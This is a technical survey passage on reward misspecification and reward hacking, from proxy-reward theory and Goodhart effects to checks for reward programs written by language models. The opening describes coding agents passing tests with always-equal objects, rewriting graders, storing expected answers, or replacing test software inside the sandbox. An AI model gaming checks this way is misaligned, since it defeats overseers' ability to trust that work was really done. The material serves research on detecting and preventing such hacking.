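A program can pass a test by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Other researchers have built training environments to study this trick and others, such as rewriting the grader or storing the expected answers. Zhang searched the false positives for signs of such tricks and found none, but the models were small and the programs were short.

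Hiding the grader makes some of this harder. Li and colleagues copy the final test into the sandbox only after the agent has finished, then delete it, so the agent can't read it. But the agent has full administrator rights in that sandbox, so before the test arrives, it could in principle replace the software that will run it. For their software repository tasks, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the agent's changes in a new sandbox and running the tests there.

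A hidden test can also have a weakness that an agent finds by trial and error. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a database. The benchmark stored predictable values, so the agent's program regenerated them when needed instead of storing them. The program passed every correctness test and ran six times as fast, but it would have lost any real user's data. More tests with equally predictable values would not have exposed this flaw.

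## How a fault in the reward reaches the learned policy

An agent learns only from the numbers its reward program returns. A fault in the code therefore changes the agent's behaviour only if the fault gives some unwanted behaviour a higher reward than the alternatives and the agent tries that behaviour during training.

### From wrong numbers to wrong behaviour

Call the intended reward R and the reward that the program computes R̃. Research on this problem usually calls them the true reward and the proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy π as

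J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · N(s,a)

where N(s,a) is the number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The program's return is therefore wrong by

J̃(π) − J(π) = Σ (R̃(s,a) − R(s,a)) · N(s,a)

An error in a state the agent never visits has no effect. But training leads the agent to visit states with high R̃ more often, including those where R̃ is high by mistake. The table shows how this happens for five common faults in the cup task.

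| Fault | Example | Distortion in the reward | Behaviour that tends to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing term | No penalty for hitting other objects | Collisions cost nothing | The hand takes the shortest route and knocks things over |
| Flipped sign | The program adds the penalty for gripping force instead of subtracting it | The term is wrong by twice its size | The hand squeezes as hard as it can |
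| Unit error | The simulator gives force in millinewtons and the program expects newtons | One term counts a thousand times too much | The hand avoids touching the cup |
| Unbounded term | Points in proportion to the hand's speed | One extreme movement can outweigh the whole task | The hand flails, or uses a flaw in the simulator to go faster |
| Repeated bonus | A point for every step of holding the cup | The total grows with time | The hand holds the cup and never delivers it |

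Suppose success earns 10 points and the program subtracts 0.01 points per newton at each step. The penalty for a grip of 5 newtons over 20 steps is then 1 point. If the simulator supplies the force in millinewtons, the penalty for the same grip is 1,000 points, and the best policy is to leave the cup alone. The opposite mistake would shrink the penalty to a thousandth of its intended size, which is almost the same as leaving it out.

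Skalse and colleagues mention two well-known cases from hand-written rewards. In a racing game, a boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, because it could get a bonus repeatedly. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task where the reward for speed has no upper limit, a better-optimised agent learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

### How much a small error can cost

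It would be reassuring if a nearly correct reward always produced a nearly correct policy. Suppose that the program is never wrong by more than ε at any step. Over a whole episode, its errors can add up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

so J̃(π) and J(π) differ by no more than this for any policy. Let π* be the best policy for the intended reward and π̃ the best for the written one. Then

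J(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) − ε/(1 − γ)

J̃(π̃) ≥ J̃(π*)

J̃(π*) ≥ J(π*) − ε/(1 − γ)

The middle line holds because π̃ is the best policy for the written reward. Together, the three lines give

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the agent's loss is 4. If the task is worth 1 and no behaviour earns less than 0, the agent can't lose more than 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the program would have to be accurate to within 0.0005 at every step. The bound is looser for longer tasks. With the same ε, it is 0.4 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.999.

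The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the errors. In an example with two rooms, the correct reward is 0.04 per step for staying in the first and zero for staying in the second. If the program gives 0.02 per step in both, its error is only 0.02 in each room, yet an agent that stays in the second loses the full 4 points. The bonus that made the DoorKey agent go in circles was also 0.02 per step.

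But a large error can be harmless. Potential-based shaping can change the reward at every step by far more than 0.02 without changing the best policy. Errors matter when they change the order of the policies, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the intended order of preference.

### Unhackable rewards

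Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise in this sense. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) < J(π′) and J̃(π) > J̃(π′)

Switching from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Whether they are hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are considered.

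Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy gains at least one point from those two rooms and loses at most one for the kitchen, so it is never worse for the owner.

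This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The proxy gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.5 on average, while the owner would give them 1 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because return is linear in the visit counts. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to any policy in the interior of the space raises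 one return and lowers the other.

The result still holds when we consider only good policies, meaning those within any fixed distance of the best proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For such a set, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant. But a particular reward program may not be such a proxy, and PPO normally trains stochastic policies.

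The theorem uses a very strict definition, which counts a reversal of any size between any two policies, including policies that training would never reach. Under this definition, almost every imperfect reward program is hackable, including many that work well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the strictness and stress that a hackable reward doesn't have to lead to hacking. Whether it does depends on which policies the training finds.

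### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the effect of a faulty reward depends on the agent's ability. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each reward, they trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true reward. With four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size.

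One of the abrupt cases was a motorway junction, where the agent controlled some of the cars. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, even though the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

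The pandemic reward omitted the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but at a political cost. In the Atari game, however, when the proxy rewarded survival with little shooting, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward, because an agent that survived longer also scored more points.

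Later work confirms that optimisation can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one, but doesn't show that this usually happens. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) solved thousands of small artificial tasks with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. As they increased the optimisation pressure, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", predicts this pattern.

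The effect of optimisation pressure is easy to calculate if the agent chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to exp(value/α), where a smaller α means stronger optimisation. Suppose there are ten behaviours. Eight earn nothing and achieve nothing, one does the task and earns 1, and one exploits a fault in the reward and earns 1.2 without doing the task.

| Optimisation | Does the task | Exploits the fault | Average proxy reward |
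|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 10% | 10% | 0.22 |
| α = 0.3 | 31% | 60% | 1.03 |
| α = 0.1 | 12% | 88% | 1.18 |
| α = 0.05 | 2% | 98% | 1.20 |

Weak optimisation triples the success rate because it mainly removes useless behaviours. With stronger optimisation, the policy uses the exploit instead of doing the task, so the success rate falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early enough to avoid this fall, but stopping early can lose some performance when optimising the proxy further would still have helped.

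Larger models don't always exploit faults more. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images and should refuse dangerous requests. Their simplest reward checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. With this reward, a much larger model acting as judge classed 42.6% of answers from a 2-billion-parameter model as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter model. Even so, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than those it had given before reinforcement learning.

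The training algorithm also affected how often models exploited the reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and deducted 1 point for anything else. RLOO, which reached high reward fastest, had a hacking rate of 67% to 68%, compared with 48% to 53% for GRPO, the slowest. GRPO's slower learning seems to have reduced hacking, although it would also slow progress under a good reward.

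Size and optimisation pressure can therefore have opposite effects. Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so a larger network mainly had more capacity to represent an exploit. A larger pretrained model also starts out better at the intended task, so it may have less to gain from an exploit. Abrupt changes with size still occur. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

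In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in coding agents that revise their programs to pass visible tests but receive no further training. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Giving an agent more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but part of it may come from models that tried to build the full system and failed.

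### When a correlation breaks down

Pan and colleagues also checked the quality of their proxies and found that, in most cases, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, even for policies that exploited the difference between the two. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on this observation.

Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive in the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition therefore excludes the true reward with its sign reversed, because its correlation is negative, and an optimised policy that is disappointing but still better than the base policy.

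The cup program that measures the hand's position fits this definition well. If the base policy nearly always holds the cup, the hand and the cup are in almost the same place, and the correlation is close to 1. Optimisation then leads the policy to the one situation in which they separate, where the hand is at the target without the cup.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let X be the improvement in proxy reward over the base policy and Y the improvement in true reward, both in standard deviations under the base policy and both averaged per step. Then

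Y ≥ (1/r) · (X − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. Let μ(s,a) be the share of time the new policy spends on each state-action pair, and μ₀(s,a) the base policy's share. Then χ² is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the new policy's visits. The bound holds only if the new policy never visits a state-action pair that the base policy doesn't.

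In this argument, the proxy is r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and averages zero under the base policy. The new policy can raise its proxy reward by visiting states where the remainder is high, but this can add at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any further gain must come from the true reward.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that take up a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² is 4 and the true reward improves by at least 0.14 standard deviations. If those situations take up only a tenth, χ² is 9 and the bound falls to −0.34, which no longer rules out hacking. A correlation of 0.9 therefore offers little protection once the new policy has moved some distance from the base policy.

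This leads to a penalty for moving away. The agent maximises

J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

The reference-policy penalty on the robot arm compared action probabilities, as the usual penalty in language model training does. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing the states the policies visit is better, because small differences in action can add up. In the insulin task, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The proxy reward in that task favoured saving money on insulin and the true reward was the patient's health, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version.

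The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher values are better, which means closer to zero in the first three columns. For the language model, a large reward model served as the true reward and a small one as the proxy.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
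| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Usual penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. The penalty on visits prevented this in all four tasks. It recovered most of the possible gain in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about a tenth in the pandemic task. For the language model, each answer counts as a single action, so the two kinds of comparison are the same and only the choice of χ² matters.

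These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could do this in practice. They also found that the network that estimates χ² had been trained too little, so some policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training it for longer helped. Their method trains the agent for the worst case among all true rewards that have the assumed correlation, r, with the proxy, and it gave better worst-case results. It still requires a value for r, and they know of no principled way to choose one.

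For reward programs written by a language model, a more basic obstacle is finding a suitable base policy to stay close to. The Minecraft agents started from recorded human play, which could serve as one. Eureka's robot hands started from random movements, and an agent that stayed close to those could not learn the task.

### Faults that a short training run hides

A probe run or a small network optimises the reward less strongly than the final training does. In the ten-behaviour example, a developer who stopped at α = 0.3 would see success triple and might approve the reward. The same program would then fail under stronger optimisation. An exploit that takes 1,000 episodes to discover would appear in the full training but not in the grid-world audit's 500-episode probe runs.

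A weak optimiser can hide a fault in a reward program, and a stronger one can make its effects worse. Anyone who reuses a reward program with a larger network, a better algorithm or a longer run needs to measure success again during the new run.

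## Frameworks for checking a reward program

A full training run is the most direct test of a reward program, but it takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed checks that don't require one. Most use recorded attempts, a second reward function or a formal description of the task, and one briefly continues training a partly trained agent. These checks are meant to detect programs that reward the wrong behaviour, which static analysis and sandboxing can't do.

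| Check | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory preference evaluation | Recorded attempts, each labelled a success or a failure | Running the program on the recordings |
| Agreement between candidates | Several programs for the same task | Comparing their code |
| Reward distance | A trusted reward function and a sample of steps | Running both functions on the sample |
| Reward machine | The stages of the task, written formally | Writing the stages and the tests for them |
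| Fork verification | A success metric and a partly trained agent | A short training run for every candidate |

### Scoring recorded attempts

A trajectory is a step-by-step record of one attempt. Trajectory preference evaluation, which is part of CARD, assumes that a good reward program gives successful trajectories higher total rewards than failed ones. The first program goes into training unchecked. In each round, Sun and colleagues collect 100 trajectories from the trained agent. When GPT-4 writes a new program, CARD runs it on these trajectories and checks how often the successes get higher totals than the failures. A program that reaches the threshold of 0.8 goes into training. Otherwise, GPT-4 receives the result as feedback and revises the program, which saves a training run.

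The check is cheap. If each attempt lasts 200 steps, 100 recordings need 20,000 calls to the reward program, while training may need millions.

Suppose that CARD checks the cup program that measures the hand instead of the cup. The program adds up the hand's progress towards the target and gives 10 points for every step on which the hand is there. The hand starts half a metre from the target, and there are four recordings:

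| Attempt | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| The hand carries the cup straight to the target | Success | 10.5 |
| The hand knocks over a glass on the way, then delivers the cup | Success | 10.5 |
| The hand drops the cup halfway and stops | Failure | 0.25 |
| The hand moves 10 centimetres the wrong way | Failure | −0.1 |

Both successes score higher than both failures, so all four comparisons are correct and the program passes. But an empty hand that moves to the target and stays there for 40 steps earns 400.5 points. No recording shows this behavior, and there is little reason to expect it, because the recordings come from an agent trained on an earlier program that may not have rewarded it.

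Adding the empty hand as a third failure would give six comparisons. Only four would be right (67%), so the program would fail. But in a larger set, a single recording of the exploit isn't enough to make the program fail. If the exploit scores higher than every success and all other failures score lower than every success, the share of wrong comparisons equals the exploit's share of the failures. With a threshold of 0.8, the program still passes if up to a fifth of the failures show the exploit.

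The check also passes the cup program with the flipped sign. Successful attempts earn 9.5 points and failed ones earn about zero, so the order is right. The flipped sign makes the task hard to learn, which a comparison of finished attempts doesn't measure.

Trajectory preference evaluation works better when a fault affects ordinary failures. Under the DoorKey program that gave 0.02 points per forward step, for example, a success in 30 forward steps earns about 1.56 points without discounting. An agent that chooses among the puzzle's seven actions at random picks "forward" about 91 times in 640 steps and earns 1.8, so the check could reject the program before any agent learned to walk in circles. But the result can depend on whether the developer discounts rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the random attempt earns only about 0.29 and the success 1.24, so the program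 would pass.

This check also requires at least one success to compare. The agent that grasped the cube but never lifted it had a success rate of 0%, so its recordings would have been useless for this check without an added demonstration.

To test the value of CARD's feedback, Sun and colleagues left out parts of it on three tasks. They report learning curves but no final success rates, so it's hard to say how much the trajectory check contributes. This kind of experiment also doesn't count the faulty programs that the check lets through, because it measures how well the agents learn.

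### Ranking the attempts and adding new ones

The second success in the table knocked over a glass, but a label of success or failure doesn't distinguish it from the first. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for a finite set of pairs:

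(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a person ranks the four attempts in the order of the table. The reward orders five of the six pairs the same way and ties the two successes, which gives a coefficient of 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. If the person also sees the empty hand at the target and ranks it fourth of five, the coefficient falls to 0.32. The measure is sensitive to both the missing glass penalty and the exploit, but again it detects the exploit only if someone has recorded it. It also takes more human work, because twenty attempts form 190 pairs, although the person may rank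 only some of them.

A more direct remedy is to train an agent on the program and add its attempts to the recordings. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, do this in a system that writes reward programs from demonstrations, without a task description or a success metric. The language model sees states from an expert's attempts and from random ones. The system scores each program by how well it separates the two:

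f(r) = E[log D(s)] over expert states + E[log(1 − D(s))] over other states

D(s) is the estimated probability that state s comes from the expert, and it rises with the reward r(s). The language model receives the states that the program scored badly and rewrites the code. The system then trains an agent on the best program, adds all the states the agent visited to the non-expert set, and repeats the search.

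In the cup task, the first agent would probably go to the target with an empty hand. Those states would join the negative examples, and a program that rewards them would get a low score in the next round. The method can find exploits that were missing from the original data if the agent discovers them within its training budget. However, all the agent's states count as negative examples, even those from attempts where it did the task well, so the negative examples overlap more with the positive ones as the agent improves.

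Sapora and colleagues used GPT-4o to write reward programs for four MuJoCo tasks. Agents trained on these programs earned 77% to 97% as much as agents trained on the simulator's own reward. The search needed about 2,000 model calls per task on average, while one Eureka search generates 80 programs.

### Agreement between candidates

If there are no recordings, the system can compare the candidate programs with one another. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, have DeepSeek-V3 write K programs and measure how rare each reward term is among them:

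U = 1 − (number of programs with a matching term) / K

Two reward terms match if either their text or their meaning, as measured by a similarity score, is at least 95% the same. A term's uncertainty is the share of programs that lack it. If 12 of 16 programs reward a short distance between cup and target, that term has an uncertainty of 0.25. A penalty for spinning the cup that appears in only one program has an uncertainty of 0.94. Mo later used a similar measure.

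URDP removes programs whose terms duplicate those of another program, so that it doesn't train agents on the same idea twice. It gives unusual programs more tuning attempts, using Bayesian optimisation to adjust the weight of each term and training an agent to test each setting. URDP uses agreement between programs to allocate the training budget, but still chooses the final program by the success metric.

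Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 simulated robot tasks.

| Benchmark | Training runs, Eureka | Training runs, URDP | Score, Eureka | Score, URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (9 tasks) | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Dexterity (20 tasks) | 80.1 | 57.8 | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| ManiSkill2 (6 tasks) | 98.7 | 32.3 | 44.9% | 79.2% |

The run counts show how many training runs each system needed to reach its best result, while the scores come from a comparison with equal numbers of runs. On Isaac Gym, the human-written reward scores 1. Yang and colleagues report that URDP needed 52.4% as many runs as Eureka, with the three benchmarks weighted equally. If every task is weighted equally, the figure is about 61%, because URDP saved the least on the benchmark with the most tasks.

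Without the uncertainty step, URDP reached similar scores but needed more training runs. The step therefore saves computation, but this result doesn't show that it detects faults. Disagreement between programs was also a poor sign of error. Many of the terms with an uncertainty above 0.9 were absent from the human-written rewards but helped the agents learn. In a task where a robot hand had to turn an object, removing a rare penalty on rotation speed made the trained policy worse. A filter that kept only the terms most programs agreed on would have removed that penalty.

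Conversely, an error that all the programs share has an uncertainty of zero.

### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance compares two reward functions by the numbers they return rather than by their code. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the first such measure that requires no training.

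Their distance has to ignore differences that don't change the best policy, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping. EPIC therefore first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ drawn independently from the same distribution. To see that this removes shaping, put γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in place of R. The expectation becomes

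E[ γ²Φ(S′) − γΦ(s′) − γΦ(S′) + Φ(s) − γ²Φ(S′) + γΦ(S) ]

The γ² terms cancel, and so do γΦ(S) and γΦ(S′), because S and S′ have the same average potential. The remaining terms, Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), cancel the shaping exactly.

EPIC then evaluates both standard forms on a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution, and computes their correlation ρ. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

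Suppose the trusted reward is a bonus for getting the cup to the target, and the cup is there in 10% of the sampled steps, always with the hand. If no sampled step shows an empty hand at the target, the program that measures the hand gives its bonus on exactly the same steps, and the distance is 0. If another 10% of steps show an empty hand at the target, the correlation falls to 0.67 and the distance rises to 0.41. So EPIC can miss the same exploit that trajectory preference evaluation missed when the sample lacks such steps. But the developer can choose the sample freely, including steps that no agent has taken yet, or even steps that are impossible in the training environment.

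EPIC can catch errors that a training run would miss. Gleave and colleagues describe a case where a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks A first and C second. If the agent can reach A during training, it goes there and the error doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. EPIC could reveal the error because it compares the rewards on all three.

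EPIC does not detect the flipped sign. With γ = 1, the sound cup program and the flipped one both consist of the same bonus plus potential-based shaping, so the EPIC distance between them is exactly 0. EPIC was designed to ignore this kind of shaping, so it also ignores shaping that makes the task much harder to learn.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising reward B when A is the right one:

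loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖A‖ is the typical size of the rewards in the sample. K measures coverage. No step may be more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as in the sample, so K is at least 1. If the sample leaves out a step that one of these policies takes, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

Even in the best case, the guarantee is weak. With K = 1, rewards of about size 1 and γ = 0.99, the return can be around 100. The distance must be below 0.00625 to guarantee a loss of at most 10, which means a correlation above 0.9999. The distance is more useful for comparing candidates, and Gleave and colleagues found that it predicted the performance of trained policies.

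*STARC* (2023) criticises EPIC for giving neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. This doesn't contradict the bound above, because the two papers define regret differently. Gleave and colleagues consider the best policy for each reward. *STARC* considers any change of policy that raises the second reward, and takes the largest loss under the first. Its definition is closer to real training, which usually stops before reaching the best policy.

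STARC distances depend on the environment's transition probabilities and also ignore how a reward is divided among possible next states, as long as its average stays the same. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 0 means two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means they rank them in almost the opposite order. Nearly all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and in *STARC*'s experiments they tracked it more closely than EPIC or an earlier alternative, DARD.

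Computing any of these distances requires a second reward function that somebody trusts. The trusted reward may still be unsuitable for training because it is too sparse, like the bonus for delivering the cup, or takes too long to compute at every step. But if no one has written down what success means, the distance can't be measured. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions from different methods, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. That assumption is doubtful for 16 programs from one language model, because a shared misreading of the task would also produce a large group.

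### Tasks written as stages

Another approach is to restrict the reward to a form that a person or program can check. One such form is a reward machine, a small diagram of the task's stages with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) gives an example that returns 1 after an agent reaches, in order, a red triangle, a green object and a blue object that isn't a triangle.

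Formally, a reward machine has a finite set of stages, a starting stage and a set of final ones. It also has a list of propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step. One function gives the next stage from the current stage and the true propositions, and another gives the reward. For the cup task, a machine might be:

```
start     -- holding cup    --> carrying   reward 0.2
carrying  -- cup at target  --> done       reward 1.0
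carrying  -- cup dropped    --> start      reward 0.0
```

Because the diagram is finite, a simple program can check every path through it. It can confirm that the last stage is reachable and add up the rewards around every loop. These checks need no training or recordings. Here the program would find that picking up the cup and dropping it earns 0.2 points each time, which is a form of reward flooding. Changing the last reward to −0.2 removes the gain. Finding all such loops in ordinary Python code would be much harder.

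Temporal logic describes a task with formulas about time. "Eventually the cup is at the target, and there is never a collision" becomes

F(cup_at_target) ∧ G(¬collision)

F means "at some point" and G means "at every point". Software can translate such formulas into machines much like the one above.

A task can be described wrongly in either notation. If the machine left out the rule for a dropped cup and checked whether the hand, rather than the cup, was at the target, an agent could pick up the cup, let go and move its hand to the target for the full reward. The loop check would not catch this error. The formula is also flawed, because the agent could satisfy it by swinging the cup over the target without stopping. Ordinary code must also compute each proposition, and that code can use the wrong field or the wrong units.

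In *ARM-FM* (2025), foundation models (large general-purpose models) write all of this from a description in words and images. One model writes the machine and the code for the propositions, another criticises them, and a person can optionally check them. Each stage also gets a plain-language instruction. The paper describes the resulting machines as easy to read and change. That makes them better suited to human review than free-form code, but the reviewer still has to notice if a stage is missing.

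### Audits that combine several checks

Some frameworks for other kinds of generated code combine checks of form, meaning and safety. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) audits controllers, which are programs that choose actions directly. The first layer of the audit runs 29 static checks in eight categories, including the function's structure, forbidden imports, output limits and unguarded divisions. Several of these faults also occur in reward programs. In one search, a check correctly flagged a controller that kept its state in a global variable. But the security warnings from the seventh version onwards were false alarms, raised by a rule that did not recognise names defined inside nested helper functions. A search that automatically rejected every flagged program would have discarded these versions.

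*VeriGuard* (2025) goes further towards checking a program's meaning. A language model writes the code for an agent's action and a precise specification of what the code must do. A verifier checks the code against the specification and returns a counterexample if they conflict, and the model revises the code. The paper reports experiments on preventing unsafe actions by language model agents, but none on reward functions.

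The same method could be useful for reward programs. For the cup task, a specification might require that the reward never falls when the cup moves closer to the target and nothing else changes. A verifier would then reject the flipped sign, which both trajectory preference evaluation and EPIC accept. But a model that writes both the specification and the code can make the same mistake in each.

### Comparing rewards from a shared checkpoint

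The remaining method again uses training, but starts from an agent that already has some skill. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that a reward program may be good for one phase of training and bad for another. For example, a dense reward for approaching a drawer handle helps a beginner, while a reward for opening the drawer helps only an agent that sometimes opens it.

RHyVE saves a checkpoint, a copy of the policy, its value estimates and the state of the training algorithm. It makes one copy for each candidate reward, continues training each copy for a short time, and measures all of them with the same success metric:

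J(h) = Eval(Train(z, h, L))

Here z is the checkpoint, h is the candidate reward, and L is the number of extra training steps. Since all copies start from the same agent, random differences in early training don't affect the comparison.

The comparisons take M × K × L updates for M checkpoints, K candidates and L updates per candidate at each checkpoint. With five checkpoints, three candidates and 20 updates each, that is 300 updates. With Eureka's 16 candidates per round, it would be 1,600. Wu and colleagues recommend the method only for small sets of candidates.

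RHyVE repeats the comparisons to see whether the same candidate keeps winning and by how much. If one candidate keeps winning from the first reliable checkpoint onwards, RHyVE uses it throughout. If a second candidate later overtakes the first and stays ahead, RHyVE switches to the second. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

The main test used FrankaCabinet, the cabinet-opening task from Isaac Gym, and three structured rewards that did not come from a language model. While the policy was weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured the dense reward. Later checkpoints showed a stable winner. Wu and colleagues then compared fixed schedules, with eight random seeds each:

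| Training | Mean peak success | Mean final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward first, switch at 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward first, switch at 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Switch at 50, smoothed with potential-based shaping | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The numbers 50 and 100 are the lengths of the first phase. Switching at 50 gave the best results and switching at 100 was much less effective, so the timing matters. Extra training alone produced about 70% of the gain in peak success from switching at 50, but it did not improve final success, where the switch seems to have helped most. Even with the best schedule, agents lost more than half of their peak performance by the end. Wu and colleagues note that results varied widely between seeds, and they don't claim that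 the schedule is better in general.

With rewards from a language model, the effect of switching depended on the set of candidates. Switching at 50 raised mean peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 in a minimally filtered set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a lightly curated one. Wu and colleagues also chose a schedule for each set on some seeds and tested it on five others. The chosen schedule reached 0.800 for the minimally filtered set. For the lightly curated set, the chosen schedule had no switch, and the paper reports its result as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another. Because there were so few seeds and the tables disagree, the results support only the narrower claim that the best schedule depends on the candidates.

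The method could not identify a better schedule in two other tasks, because every schedule reached the maximum in ball balancing and no agent achieved meaningful success in cube stacking.

RHyVE can detect when a reward no longer helps the agent improve, which recordings and reward distances don't measure. It has trouble with faults like the flipped sign because they do the most damage early in training, when its rankings are least reliable. Like a probe run, it also misses exploits that develop slowly and faults that the success metric doesn't cover.

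### Proposals for safe templates and human approval

In their January 2026 position paper *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu argue that people should describe goals for groups of cooperating agents in ordinary language and leave the reward code to language models. They acknowledge that such code can be wrong or unsafe and propose four safeguards. A second language model or a formal verifier would check each reward for safety violations. The model writing the rewards would have to fill in safe templates. Developers would test rewards extensively in simulation, and people would have to approve any reward change in safety-critical applications.

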